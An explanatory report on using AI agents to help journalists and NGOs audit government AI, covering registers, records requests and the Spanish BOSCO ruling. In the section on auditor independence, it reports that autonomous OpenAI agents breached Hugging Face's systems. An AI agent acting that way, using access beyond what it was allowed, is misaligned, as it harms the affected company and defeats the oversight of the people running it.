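# Can AI-powered tools let outsiders audit the AI systems that governments deploy?

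## What an outside audit of government AI is, and what AI agents could add

Public bodies use artificial intelligence to select welfare recipients for investigation, answer residents' questions about benefits and sort incoming cases. A government AI system is software that scores, sorts, answers or decides for a public body using either a learned model, whose rules come from past data rather than from a programmer, or a language model, which produces text. An outside audit is a structured test of such a system by people neither employed nor commissioned by its operator or vendor. Journalists, academics and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) do most of this work, usually with little money and few staff.

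Suppose a city's welfare office uses a model to give every recipient a fraud-risk score, then sends investigators to the people with the highest scores. Rotterdam ran such a model, which *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes as biased against immigrants. A newsroom of five wants to know which facts about a person raise the score, whether some group gets more visits than its conduct warrants, and how many visits find nothing. The city has published one paragraph about the software. A formal register of algorithms might not help the reporters much more. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) studied one such register and found its information "too abstract to be meaningful for external actors". The reporters therefore have to investigate for themselves, and the city only has to give them the help the law requires.

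### Who counts as an outsider

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares AI auditing with audit schemes in fields such as finance, food and nursing care, starts from the usual classification of audits by who conducts them. A company that checks its own product conducts a first-party audit. A contractual counterparty, or someone it hires, conducts a second-party audit. A nominally independent body that takes on the specific job of auditing, typically with set standards to apply, conducts a third-party audit. The watchdog work of journalists, academics and non-profits is "not conventionally considered" an audit at all, even though it produced some of the most striking findings of algorithmic harm. Hartmann and colleagues instead count anyone without a contractual tie to the developer as a third party, which includes reporters, affected communities and regulators.

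In the welfare city, the office could review its own model. Its staff can see everything, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits and that outsiders do not regard such audits as credible. The office could instead hire a consultancy, but the value of that audit would depend largely on what the consultants were allowed to examine. When HireVue, a company that sells automated job interviews, commissioned an audit, the auditors reviewed the documentation of a single assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models, according to Raji and colleagues.

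It is harder to say whether state audit offices count as outsiders. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and inspectors general work inside the agencies. Both can see files that reporters can't, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article, proposes that they audit agencies' AI systems as well. But they are part of the state they examine, and Hartmann and colleagues say that a regulator lacks genuine independence when it inspects state-run systems. That is probably too harsh on an office that answers to a legislature. The practical problem for the newsroom is that an audit office chooses its own subjects and may never audit one city's fraud model.

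Good evidence shows that independence changes what auditors report. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firm they audited. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Neither study concerned AI or public agencies, but repeat business and familiarity could plausibly have the same effect on a city's consultants.

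Independent auditors usually get less access than hired ones. An operator opens its files to a hired auditor partly because the contract lets it set the scope and, often, control what the auditor discloses. It has no such contract with an outsider, and outsiders who do get access tend to get it on the operator's terms. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a recent case involving a company. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

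The law can remove this trade-off. In American nursing homes the regulator, not the home, picks the inspectors, who still visit the premises and read clinical records. Every audit scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed gave its auditors some confidential access, whereas third parties who examine AI products have struggled to get it. Freedom of information law gives outsiders a little of this access to government systems. Reporters have no equivalent right to a private company's files, so audit results do not transfer directly between companies and agencies.

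### What there is to audit

How much an outsider can audit depends first on the kind of system the agency runs. A model that scores people from official records, like the fraud model, uses information the agency already holds, such as their age, household and past claims. They never enter anything into it themselves and may not know that they have a score. A reporter cannot test it with an invented recipient, because an invented recipient has no file. An auditor needs either the model itself or a large set of scores together with records of what happened to the people afterwards. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used scores to audit COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A Florida sheriff's office supplied the scores in response to a records request. ProPublica's analysis, which Verma and colleagues give as an example of an AI audit, found bias against Black defendants.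 The vendor disputed the finding, but neither side's argument required ProPublica to see the model.

A chatbot open to the public is much easier to reach. Anyone can question it, as reporters did with New York City's MyCity chatbot. An auditor has to ask enough questions, word them as residents would, and know the correct answer to each. Outsiders still can't see the written instructions that steer the chatbot, or whether the vendor has replaced the model between tests.

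Language models that staff use internally, for example to summarise a file or draft a decision letter, give outsiders the least to examine. There is no public page to test, and a caseworker handles the output before it affects the person it concerns. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's AI register, notes that algorithms in public services often redistribute discretion among frontline workers, software and managers instead of eliminating it. A faulty summary therefore proves little by itself. The auditor has to obtain prompts, logs and staff guidance, and then establish whether caseworkers correct the text or just sign it.

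### Levels of access and ways of working

Auditors classify their access to a system by how much of it they can see. With black-box access, they "can only query the system and observe its outputs", a definition Hartmann and colleagues take from Stephen Casper and co-authors. With white-box access, they can also see the model's internals. Grey-box access falls between the two, for example when the auditor gets the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer. The newsroom in the welfare city has less than black-box access because it cannot query the fraud model. This is common with government systems. Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders depend on voluntary access and sometimes get only documents, as happened to the researchers who studied the algorithm Austria's employment service used to assess job seekers.

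A records request is a demand for documents under a freedom of information law. It can produce material that testing cannot, such as contracts, validation reports or occasionally the model file. The agency may delay, black out passages or refuse, often citing a vendor's trade secrets.

A sock puppet is an invented user that an auditor creates to see how a system responds. An auditor might ask a benefits chatbot the same question while posing as a single parent and then as a pensioner, and compare the answers.

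Scraping is the automated collection of what a website displays. It works for published decisions, register entries and search results, but not for anything the site does not show.

### What an AI agent can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, files and code. The model reads the goal, chooses an action such as opening a page or running a script, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it treats the task as finished. If the welfare office releases a folder of scanned spreadsheets, an agent can write a program to extract the tables, run it, find that it fails on the fortieth page and rewrite it without human help.

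METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability as a "time horizon", the human completion time of tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour, and the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

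Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days for a skilled person who is new to the project. The figure measures the task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The exact number is less reliable than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

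None of METR's figures comes from an audit of a government system, and they apply better to some audit tasks than to others. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, automatically scored work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Writing a scraper is similar, because it is easy to check whether the scraper returns the pages. So is writing code that compares how often a model flags two groups. Reading 900 pages of procurement files is less similar, because a missed paragraph raises no error message. Browsing a benefits portal as a sock puppet is also less similar, because it depends on how the live site behaves. Drafting a records request is quick, but only an official's reply, perhaps months later, shows whether the wording worked. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result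 instead of relying on an automatic test.

AI agents are weaker still at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. An audit is an evaluation of an AI system, so this result applies fairly directly to the newsroom, whose reporters should expect to choose the question and the test themselves. Models have also fallen short at office work. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models, including the two in the title, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met its standard for an employee.

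### Labour or access

Auditors had software tools long before they had AI agents. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools found by September 2023 and interviewed 35 people who build or use them. Over 180 of the tools helped with standards (checklists, statements of principle and documentation templates), and over 110 measured a model's performance. About 40 helped to collect data, including Selenium, which automates a browser and so can run sock puppets, and MuckRock, a service for filing records requests. About a dozen supported advocacy after an audit, and two helped to communicate results. The researchers found no tools for cleaning and managing the data, which several interviewees described as the most laborious part of the work.

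Those interviews contain the best argument that a shortage of labour holds outside audits back. A journalist said that scrapers almost always have to be custom-built and that they "break all the time". An auditor at a government agency said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", along with their columns and whether it makes sense to join them. The auditor already had access to the tables and still faced this tedious work with code and data, which is what agents are best at. The journalist also argued that inside access "can actually be a trap", because the view from inside is narrow and the outputs are what affect people's lives. If that is right, a small newsroom mainly lacks labour, which agents can supply.

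Others in the same interviews wanted the power to compel access to data, which no software provides. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," said an auditor from civil society, who added that the people given access are usually those willing to say nice things. Raji and colleagues call the lack of access to data and systems "the most significant vulnerability" of AI auditing. Hartmann and colleagues find that the European Union's AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to data, and they agree with Casper and co-authors that black-box access is not enough for an audit. On this view, an agent can speed up the rest of an audit but cannot get auditors the access they need.

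Some recent laboratory evidence suggests that access to a model and the queries and computing power used to test it can partly substitute for each other. Goyal and colleagues varied all three and measured how well the audit went. More queries and computing power helped more than access in estimating a gap between two groups, but access was decisive in catching a developer who had doctored the answers. They ran both tests on their own small classifiers, not on any agency's system, and the result applies only in part to the welfare city. More queries can substitute for access only when the system accepts queries. An agent can send ten thousand questions to a public chatbot, but it cannot query a fraud model that runs on the city's own servers.

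The answer may therefore differ from one government system to the next, and it is least obvious for records requests. Extra labour might improve access there, since a newsroom that can draft, track and appeal fifty requests could obtain files it would never have got with five, but all fifty could also be refused. The useful evidence would show whether auditors with agents reach findings about government agencies that auditors without them could not, and, when they fail, whether they ran out of working hours or were refused by an official entitled to do so.

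## Finding out which AI systems a government uses

A newsroom has to know that a system exists before it can ask for the system's records. It can search official registers, procurement notices, budgets, parliamentary evidence, job adverts and vendors' web pages, listed here roughly from least to most effort. Registers come first because they are free, structured and easy for an AI agent to download. The other sources mostly help to find what the registers leave out.

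### What the registers contain

American federal agencies must list their AI uses every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget publishes the combined inventory. The edition of 14 April 2026 has 3,611 entries, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Only 1,818 entries describe systems that agencies have deployed or piloted. A Brookings Institution researcher told FedScoop that the growth probably reflects better reporting, new uses and NASA, whose list grew sharply.

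OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out what agencies may omit. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. Other agencies may report twenty common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and sorting email, unless a use is high-impact. A language model that helps caseworkers write letters may therefore appear only as a tick on a list. Agencies may also withhold an entry from the public version for the reasons that freedom of information law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department acknowledges its inventory is incomplete for legal reasons. Some gaps are errors. In an earlier review of 23 agencies' inventories, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told 15 agencies to add required information and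 bring their data into line with the guidance.

Britain's register is much smaller, with 125 records published by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Public bodies fill in a template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), for each tool. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), central government must file a record for any tool, in pilot or full use, that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. A department publishes nothing about a tool if it would refuse to confirm the tool's existence in reply to a freedom of information request. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* also accepts a plan to publish in place of a record, which weakens the requirement.

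UK councils and police forces have no duty to file algorithmic transparency records. The government's *Algorithmic transparency records* lists nine councils among the organisations that have filed. DSIT, the department responsible for the transparency standard, counted two police submissions in its *Response* to a records request. A British newsroom investigating its own city would probably find no entry, and could conclude very little from that.

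The Dutch register does include cities. One entry, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, covers software called AVOLA that advises staff on whether an applicant qualifies for benefits. Its main fields, in the register's machine translation, are these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Category and status | "Impactful algorithms"; in use since June 2022 |
| Goal and impact | Advises staff on the right to benefits and lets residents check their own chances; puts the chance of error as "small" |
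| Considerations | Advantages only |
| Human intervention | A professional always decides and may depart from the advice |
| Risk management | A human rights assessment (IAMA) "will be conducted in Q02 2024" |
| Legal basis | Three Dutch laws, with article numbers |
| Impact assessment | A data protection assessment and the IAMA |
| Data | A questionnaire and DigiD, the state login system; the text stops at a comma |
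| Technical design | "Decision rules", without the rules |
| External provider | Bizzomate |

Rotterdam last edited its entry for AVOLA on 18 July 2024, after the second quarter had ended, but it still describes the human rights assessment as forthcoming in one field while listing it in another. A reporter could request the assessment by name. The entry doesn't include an error rate. It also describes fixed rules rather than a learned model, so AVOLA may not be a government AI system in the sense used here.

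The register lists five similar entries, and all five have "Field not filled in" under impact assessment. One is Rotterdam's model for choosing which benefit recipients to re-examine, which the city has not used since the beginning of 2022. The register classes this model as a high-risk AI system, so its blank impact assessment field is more useful to an auditor than most of the completed fields in AVOLA's entry.

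The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to run another register, a database of high-risk AI systems (Article 71). Providers must register these systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of them (Article 49). High-risk systems include software that evaluates eligibility for public benefits. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section open only to the Commission and national authorities, so reporters cannot see some of the systems they most want to find.

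The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, including the classification that registration depends on, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. A newsroom should check which date is in force before it draws conclusions from a missing entry. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance, and these systems have often affected the most people.

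### Looking beyond the registers

Procurement notices usually give a buyer, a supplier, a price and a date, which makes them the best check on a register. They omit models that an agency builds itself, purchases too small to advertise, and AI features that a supplier adds to software the agency already has. The wording can also hide what a system does. A tender for "case management with risk analytics" could be for a fraud model or a dashboard.

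Budgets show where an agency expects savings, but rarely how it will choose the people affected. Since the Autumn Budget of 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion by the end of 2030–31 from its work on fraud, error and debt, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer of 22 October 2026. The answer lists the measures behind that figure, including the extension of Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, are correct. The list does not mention a model that chooses which claims to review.

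In November 2026 the department told MPs that it was running a live test of such a model. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department said staff will make all the decisions. Its October answer was to an MP who had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The department told him that it did not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. That statement may have been accurate even if the test was already running, since a review is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff decides whether to refer a claim. A better question would have covered any software, including software under test, that scores, ranks or selects claims for any kind of check.

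Parliamentary evidence often has to be read closely. In 2025 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that its model for Universal Credit advances, which are early loans to new claimants, was its only machine learning model "deployed at scale in live service", an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*. That phrase excludes models in testing or small-scale use. Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* counted "between nine and 12" AI technologies in use at the department, based on a register kept by the legal charity Public Law Project, released documents and the department's own accounts. The two counts probably differ mostly because the department's covers only machine learning models deployed at scale.

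Officials sometimes reveal more when MPs question them in person. The department's most senior civil servant told a committee that it was developing models for undeclared partners, self-employment and capital, as The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported. He added that publishing too much could help fraudsters. A later search for documents could start from those three subjects. Letters to committees are useful too. One supplied the first public figures on the advances model, which had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

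Job adverts can provide some of the details that officials leave vague. An advert for a data scientist to "maintain risk models" suggests that a team exists, and it may name the team's software, but it doesn't show that any model affects a real case. Adverts also disappear when they close, so an agent that saves them every week would be more useful than relying on a person to remember to check.

On their own pages, vendors readily describe their products but give little evidence. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the FactSheet, a form of 23 open questions that vendors complete for the GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments. They collected 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored each form from one to three on a published transparency rubric and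 settled disagreements by discussion.

Vendors scored best on describing what their product is for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data, some with answers as vague as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, including 18 that named a measure but gave no number. No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset. Several vendors told the researchers that they treated the form as a way to attract customers, which makes sense because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. The forms can still help an auditor choose a target, since they are a decent guide to which products exist and what agencies buy them to do, but they are almost useless for judging whether a product works.

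By now the newsroom will have facts about one system in several places and will need a common form to record them. Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026) provide one in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, hosted by the digital rights group Derechos Digitales. They wrote it with a UNESCO-supported network of civil society groups after mapping 27 registers and similar projects. Most of those projects recorded a system's name and agency, fewer recorded the vendor or contract, and almost none recorded how well the system worked for different population groups or how to complain. The tool has 50 questions, 32 of them marked as core, on matters such as contract value and whether the government has a right to audit the vendor. Users should answer only from documents about the specific system and otherwise choose "Unclear". An agent can fill in much of the form if it follows that rule and attaches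 the passage that supports each answer. The newsroom can then use the questions marked "Unclear" to draft a records request.

### Matching purchases against a register

An AI agent can search for undeclared systems by comparing what a government buys with what it registers. It first downloads the government's AI register and every tender, contract award and spending decision it can get. It searches each document for software that might score, sort, answer or decide, and extracts the buyer, supplier, product, purpose and dates. It then standardises the names, since one department may appear under several, and looks for a register entry with the same buyer and either the same supplier or the same purpose. It lists the purchases that have no matching entry, removes those that the register's rules exempt, and leaves the rest for a reporter to read.

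Greece would be a good place to try this because public bodies there must publish their administrative decisions on a national platform, Diavgeia, which holds more than 71 million of them. For *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025), Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues downloaded 1,061,438 decisions from 2021 and converted over a terabyte of files into 4 gigabytes of compressed text. They also built a question-answering system in which a search engine finds the eight decisions whose words best match the question, and a language model writes an answer from them, citing each decision's official code.

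The researchers tested the system on 500 questions that another model had written from single documents, and it gave an equivalent answer 66.6% of the time. They also wrote 20 questions about five public bodies, such as how much a body had spent. The system got 14 fully right, three partly right and three wrong. The paper reports this as 85% accuracy, but its own formula, which gives half credit for a partly right answer, yields 77.5%. The system scored lowest, at 60%, on adding up sums of money. Each of the five bodies had one to six decisions in the test, whereas the largest publisher in the dataset, the Aristotle University of Thessaloniki, has 24,997.

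The paper also proposes two tools that the researchers did not build. One is an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would flag odd spending, missing signatures and contradictions as decisions appear. The other is a group of agents that would debate each decision from different institutional points of view. The researchers did not look for AI purchases or compare any decision with a register, so the dataset shows that the raw material is manageable but doesn't show whether the matching works.

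Newer language models would answer these questions better than the small 2024 model that Antoniou and colleagues used, but the search would still limit them. Eight documents may be enough to answer a question about one body, but not to list every AI purchase. A search that matches words will also miss contracts that don't use the expected ones. To find undeclared systems, an agent has to read and label every decision, or at least every purchase.

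### False matches, new names and unused systems

An agent that reads every government decision can raise more false alarms than correct flags, because AI purchases are rare. Suppose that 50 of a government's 10,000 decisions are AI purchases, and that the agent finds 45 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 90%. But it also flags 199 ordinary purchases, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is only 18%. A reporter can read all 244 flagged documents in a few days, but publishing them unchecked as a list of secret algorithms would be a serious mistake, because most of them are ordinary purchases.

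A contract wrongly matched to a register entry is harder to notice than one wrongly flagged as unregistered. If a supplier sells a department both a chatbot and a fraud model, and the department has registered only the chatbot, an agent that compares only names will match the fraud contract to the chatbot's entry and fail to flag it. Requiring the purpose to match as well catches some of these errors. Software that misreads scanned text can also cause false matches.

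Systems also change names between years. OMB gives each American entry a permanent identifier, but agencies may delete the identifiers from the public file, so outsiders then have to track a system by its name and description. An agency must report a system's retirement in only one inventory and can leave the system out of later ones. If an entry disappears, the agency could therefore have retired the system, renamed it or decided to withhold it.

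Outsiders can find leads by comparing dated copies of government disclosures. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes an Australian project that saves each version of federal agencies' AI transparency statements and compares the texts. In April 2026 the education department rewrote its statement, and Claude Opus 5.5, which reads the changes for the project, flagged that the department had dropped a commitment that the public would not interact with a chatbot. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education* shows the change. The change to the document is real and a good lead, but it doesn't prove that a chatbot exists. The project warns that site redesigns, blocks on automated visitors and badly extracted PDFs can create false changes.

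A register can also lead a newsroom to a system that nobody uses. Nearly half of the American entries describe neither a deployed system nor a pilot, and the British register has labels for tools that are not yet deployed or have been retired. An agency may forget to update a tool's status. Before spending weeks on a candidate, the newsroom should look outside the register for signs that the system is in use, such as recent payments, staff instructions or letters to the people affected. If it finds none, a short records request for the dates of operation and the number of cases processed would show whether the system was used, with less work than a full audit.

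## Asking for the records, with AI drafting the requests

Once the newsroom knows that the welfare office uses a fraud model, it can ask for the files. Under most freedom of information laws, anyone may request records, and the public body must release them or give a legal ground for withholding them. One Spanish organisation spent seven years on a request for a single program's code, so drafting the letter faster with a language model helps little unless the reporters also ask for the right records.

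### What to ask for

Each kind of record allows a different check. The last three rows apply to language models, such as a benefits chatbot or a tool that summarises files for caseworkers.

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Variable list, with definitions | See which facts about a person the model uses, and spot stand-ins for nationality or disability |
| Model file | Score invented cases and measure how much each fact counts |
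| Source code | Check how the office prepares the data and where it sets the cut-off for a visit |
| Training data | See whose past cases the model learned from, and who labelled them |
| Evaluations | Learn which errors the agency already knows about |
| Contracts | Find out who owns the model, what the supplier had to deliver and whether the city may audit it |
| Outcome figures | Count the investigations that found nothing |
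| Prompts | Read the instructions that steer the model's answers |
| Model version, with dates | Tell whether two tests examined the same system |
| Logs | Compare what people typed with what the model produced |

Reporters should specifically request the model file as well as the source code. When a program applies fixed rules, the code contains all of them. But a learned model's code mostly prepares the data and runs the calculation, and the weight given to each fact is usually stored in a separate file. With only the code, reporters could describe the model's inputs but couldn't work out anyone's score. Reporters obtained the model file for Rotterdam's fraud model through freedom of information requests.

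The variable list is the easiest record to request because it is usually a few pages long and contains no personal data. Training data is much harder to get because it consists of real people's files. An auditor who can't get it can ask how many cases it contains, which years they come from and how officials chose them. How the cases were chosen matters most for a fraud model, since a model trained on past investigations learns partly from whom investigators happened to suspect.

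If there is time for more than one round of requests, contracts and evaluations should come first, because they name other documents to ask for. A contract's schedule of deliverables, for example, might list a "validation report, version 2". An official is less likely to misread a request for that report than a request for evidence that the model is fair.

### A broad request and a narrow one

A newsroom in a hurry, or an AI agent told to be thorough, might write this:

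> Please provide any and all records, including emails, concerning the use of artificial intelligence, algorithms or automated decision-making in the administration of benefits since 2015.

A narrower letter about the fraud model could read:

> Please send me these records about the model that selects benefit recipients for investigation, as in use on 1 October 2026:
>
> 1. the list of input variables and their definitions;
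> 2. the latest report that measures the model's accuracy or compares its results between groups of recipients;
> 3. the schedule of deliverables in the supplier's contract;
> 4. for 2025, the number of recipients the model selected, the number you investigated and the number of investigations that found no error.
>
> I am not asking for emails or for anything that identifies a recipient. If you withhold part of a document, please release the rest and name the exemption. If the whole request would exceed the cost limit, please tell me which items you could answer within it.

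To answer the first letter, somebody has to search eleven years of mailboxes for words that appear in every newsletter about digital services. The second is a request for three documents and a few counts, which one official in the benefits department could probably find in an afternoon.

Records officials dislike the features of the first letter. The FOIA Advisory Committee, which advises the American government on its Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), surveyed 193 current and recent federal records officials between January and March 2026. According to its *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), the officials found emails the most difficult records to process, and complained of "any and all" requests, keyword searches and requests covering fifteen or twenty years. They said that working out the scope with the requester helped most with frustrating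 requests. A newsroom loses that chance if an AI agent sends the letter and no reporter knows it well enough to discuss it on the phone.

AI drafts tend to resemble the first letter. In May 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, published guidance for officials on AI-written requests. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* says officials had reported that such requests can be very long and repetitive, ask for more information, and make it harder to identify what the sender wants. Some might cite ICO decisions or case law that don't exist. None of this makes a request invalid, and officials must still answer it. The ICO suggests that requesters check whether their drafts ask for too much, contain factual errors or sound abrupt.

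An unclear request also delays the reply. mySociety, the charity behind the request-sending website WhatDoTheyKnow, points out in *New ICO guidance* that a British authority's 20 working days to reply start again if it has to ask what a request means. An agent is more useful for narrowing a request. It can search registers, contracts and committee papers for the titles of documents that probably exist, and the reporter can then ask for just a few of them.

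A named reporter should still send the request. A British request is valid only if it gives the requester's real name, and the ICO refers officials to that rule if they suspect that a bot is filing requests without human involvement.

### Grounds for refusal

The obvious objection to releasing a model file or code that a company wrote is that it would expose the company's trade secrets and intellectual property. That objection is much weaker for a list of variables or a table of error rates. The newsroom should therefore request each item separately, rather than asking for "the algorithm", so that a good reason to withhold one item isn't used to withhold the others.

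Personal data exemptions protect the people in the training data and logs. Removing names may not be enough, because neighbours could recognise a household with seven children and a rare benefit. Requesting only counts and column headings avoids most of the problem. Those people can separately request their own data under data protection law. People now use AI to write these requests too, and the ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 November, tells organisations how to handle them.

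Agencies that run fraud models can cite law enforcement as a reason to withhold records, arguing that people who know the rules can evade them. The argument is plausible for the cut-off score, or for a variable that claimants control, such as the day they file. It is hard to see how knowing the model's error rate would help anyone cheat.

Refusals for cost or vexatiousness depend on how the newsroom behaves. A British authority can refuse a request that would exceed a cost limit, but it must help the requester narrow it. It can also refuse vexatious requests. The ICO's examples include using AI to send repeated requests for substantially similar information, to pursue matters the authority has already declared closed, or to send many related requests as part of a group campaign. A newsroom that asks fifty councils the same question is probably safe, since each council gets only one request,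 but an AI agent that automatically follows up every refusal could soon fit the ICO's examples.

Agencies also argue that disclosure would help attackers. Spanish courts examined that argument, along with an objection based on intellectual property, in the leading case on access to government code.

### The BOSCO judgment

BOSCO is a program that checks whether a Spanish household qualifies for a discount on its electricity bill. Civio, a non-profit that does journalism and campaigns for transparency, noticed errors in the program's results and in 2018 asked the responsible ministry for the technical documents and source code. Half a million people had been refused the discount although they might have been eligible, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*.

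In February 2019 Spain's transparency council granted Civio access to BOSCO's technical specification, the test results and any other deliverable that would explain how the system worked, but not to the code. Civio went to court and lost twice before the case reached the Supreme Court, whose judgment recounts this history (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). The first judge, in December 2021, cited intellectual property and, as Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022) reported, a danger to public security and national defence.

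The National Court agreed in April 2024. It held that public bodies can own intellectual property in their software, and it relied on a report by the official whose unit ran BOSCO. He argued that an attacker who studied the code could find a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker might then reach connected tax and social security databases, learn which applicants were disabled or victims of gender violence, or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The court added that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that judges could still review each decision. In practice, judicial review is a weak check on the software, because a household that gets a wrong refusal can rarely tell that the software caused it, and a single appeal won't reveal an error that recurs in thousands of cases.

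At the Supreme Court hearing in July 2025, Civio asked that, if it couldn't have all the code, it at least get the part that takes the decision, so it could compare that part with the conditions in the law. On 11 September 2025 the court allowed the appeal and ruled that the ministry should provide the full source code. The judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, according to a published summary of the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025).

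Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code* describes the ruling as barring the state from using intellectual property to prevent public scrutiny. That reading is probably too broad, because the court's summary describes a weighing of interests. In a June 2026 lecture, the judge who drafted the judgment still listed intellectual property and public security among the limits on access to code (Quintana, 2026). An agency with a more sensitive system could therefore win a similar case.

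Even the winner had to wait. At the end of 2025, Civio reported in its annual management report, it still didn't have the code.

BOSCO applies conditions set out in Spanish regulations, so it is not a government AI system in the sense used here, and its code should be enough to check its decisions. A newsroom that wanted a learned model would have to persuade a court that the same reasoning covers the model file. That seems reasonable, since the file determines the result just as BOSCO's code does. But an agency could object that a file built from thousands of claimants' records might reveal something about them, an objection it could not easily make about BOSCO's rules.

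### Prompts and outputs as public records

Freedom of information requests may be the only way for outsiders to audit language models that staff use internally. The ICO says that when staff use AI for work, freedom of information law covers their prompts and the text the tool generates, if the authority holds them. If a tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. An authority can't withhold an AI output merely because it is inaccurate, which helps auditors looking for errors.

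British journalists have already obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the minister for science and technology. He had asked ChatGPT to draft a speech, explain policy and suggest podcasts to appear on, according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*. Journalists could request the prompts because he had typed them on a government device.

A caseworker's prompts would be harder to get, because they are likely to contain a claimant's details. The newsroom could start by asking for the standing instructions that the office or its supplier gives the tool, the model's name and version, and the date of each change. It should also ask how long the tool keeps conversations. If it keeps them for thirty days, a request that takes two months to write will arrive too late for many of the logs. The ICO tells authorities to move official information from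 AI tools into their normal records systems, but an official says in the ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that the guidance "does not change the law".

### How much the records offices can handle

US federal agencies had trouble answering records requests before AI-written ones became common. They fully granted 12.1% of the requests they processed in fiscal 2024, though the processed requests include some that turned up no records. In fiscal 2025 they received a record 1.7 million requests, a million more than a decade earlier, according to *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, an essay by the lawyer Adam Marshall published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average.

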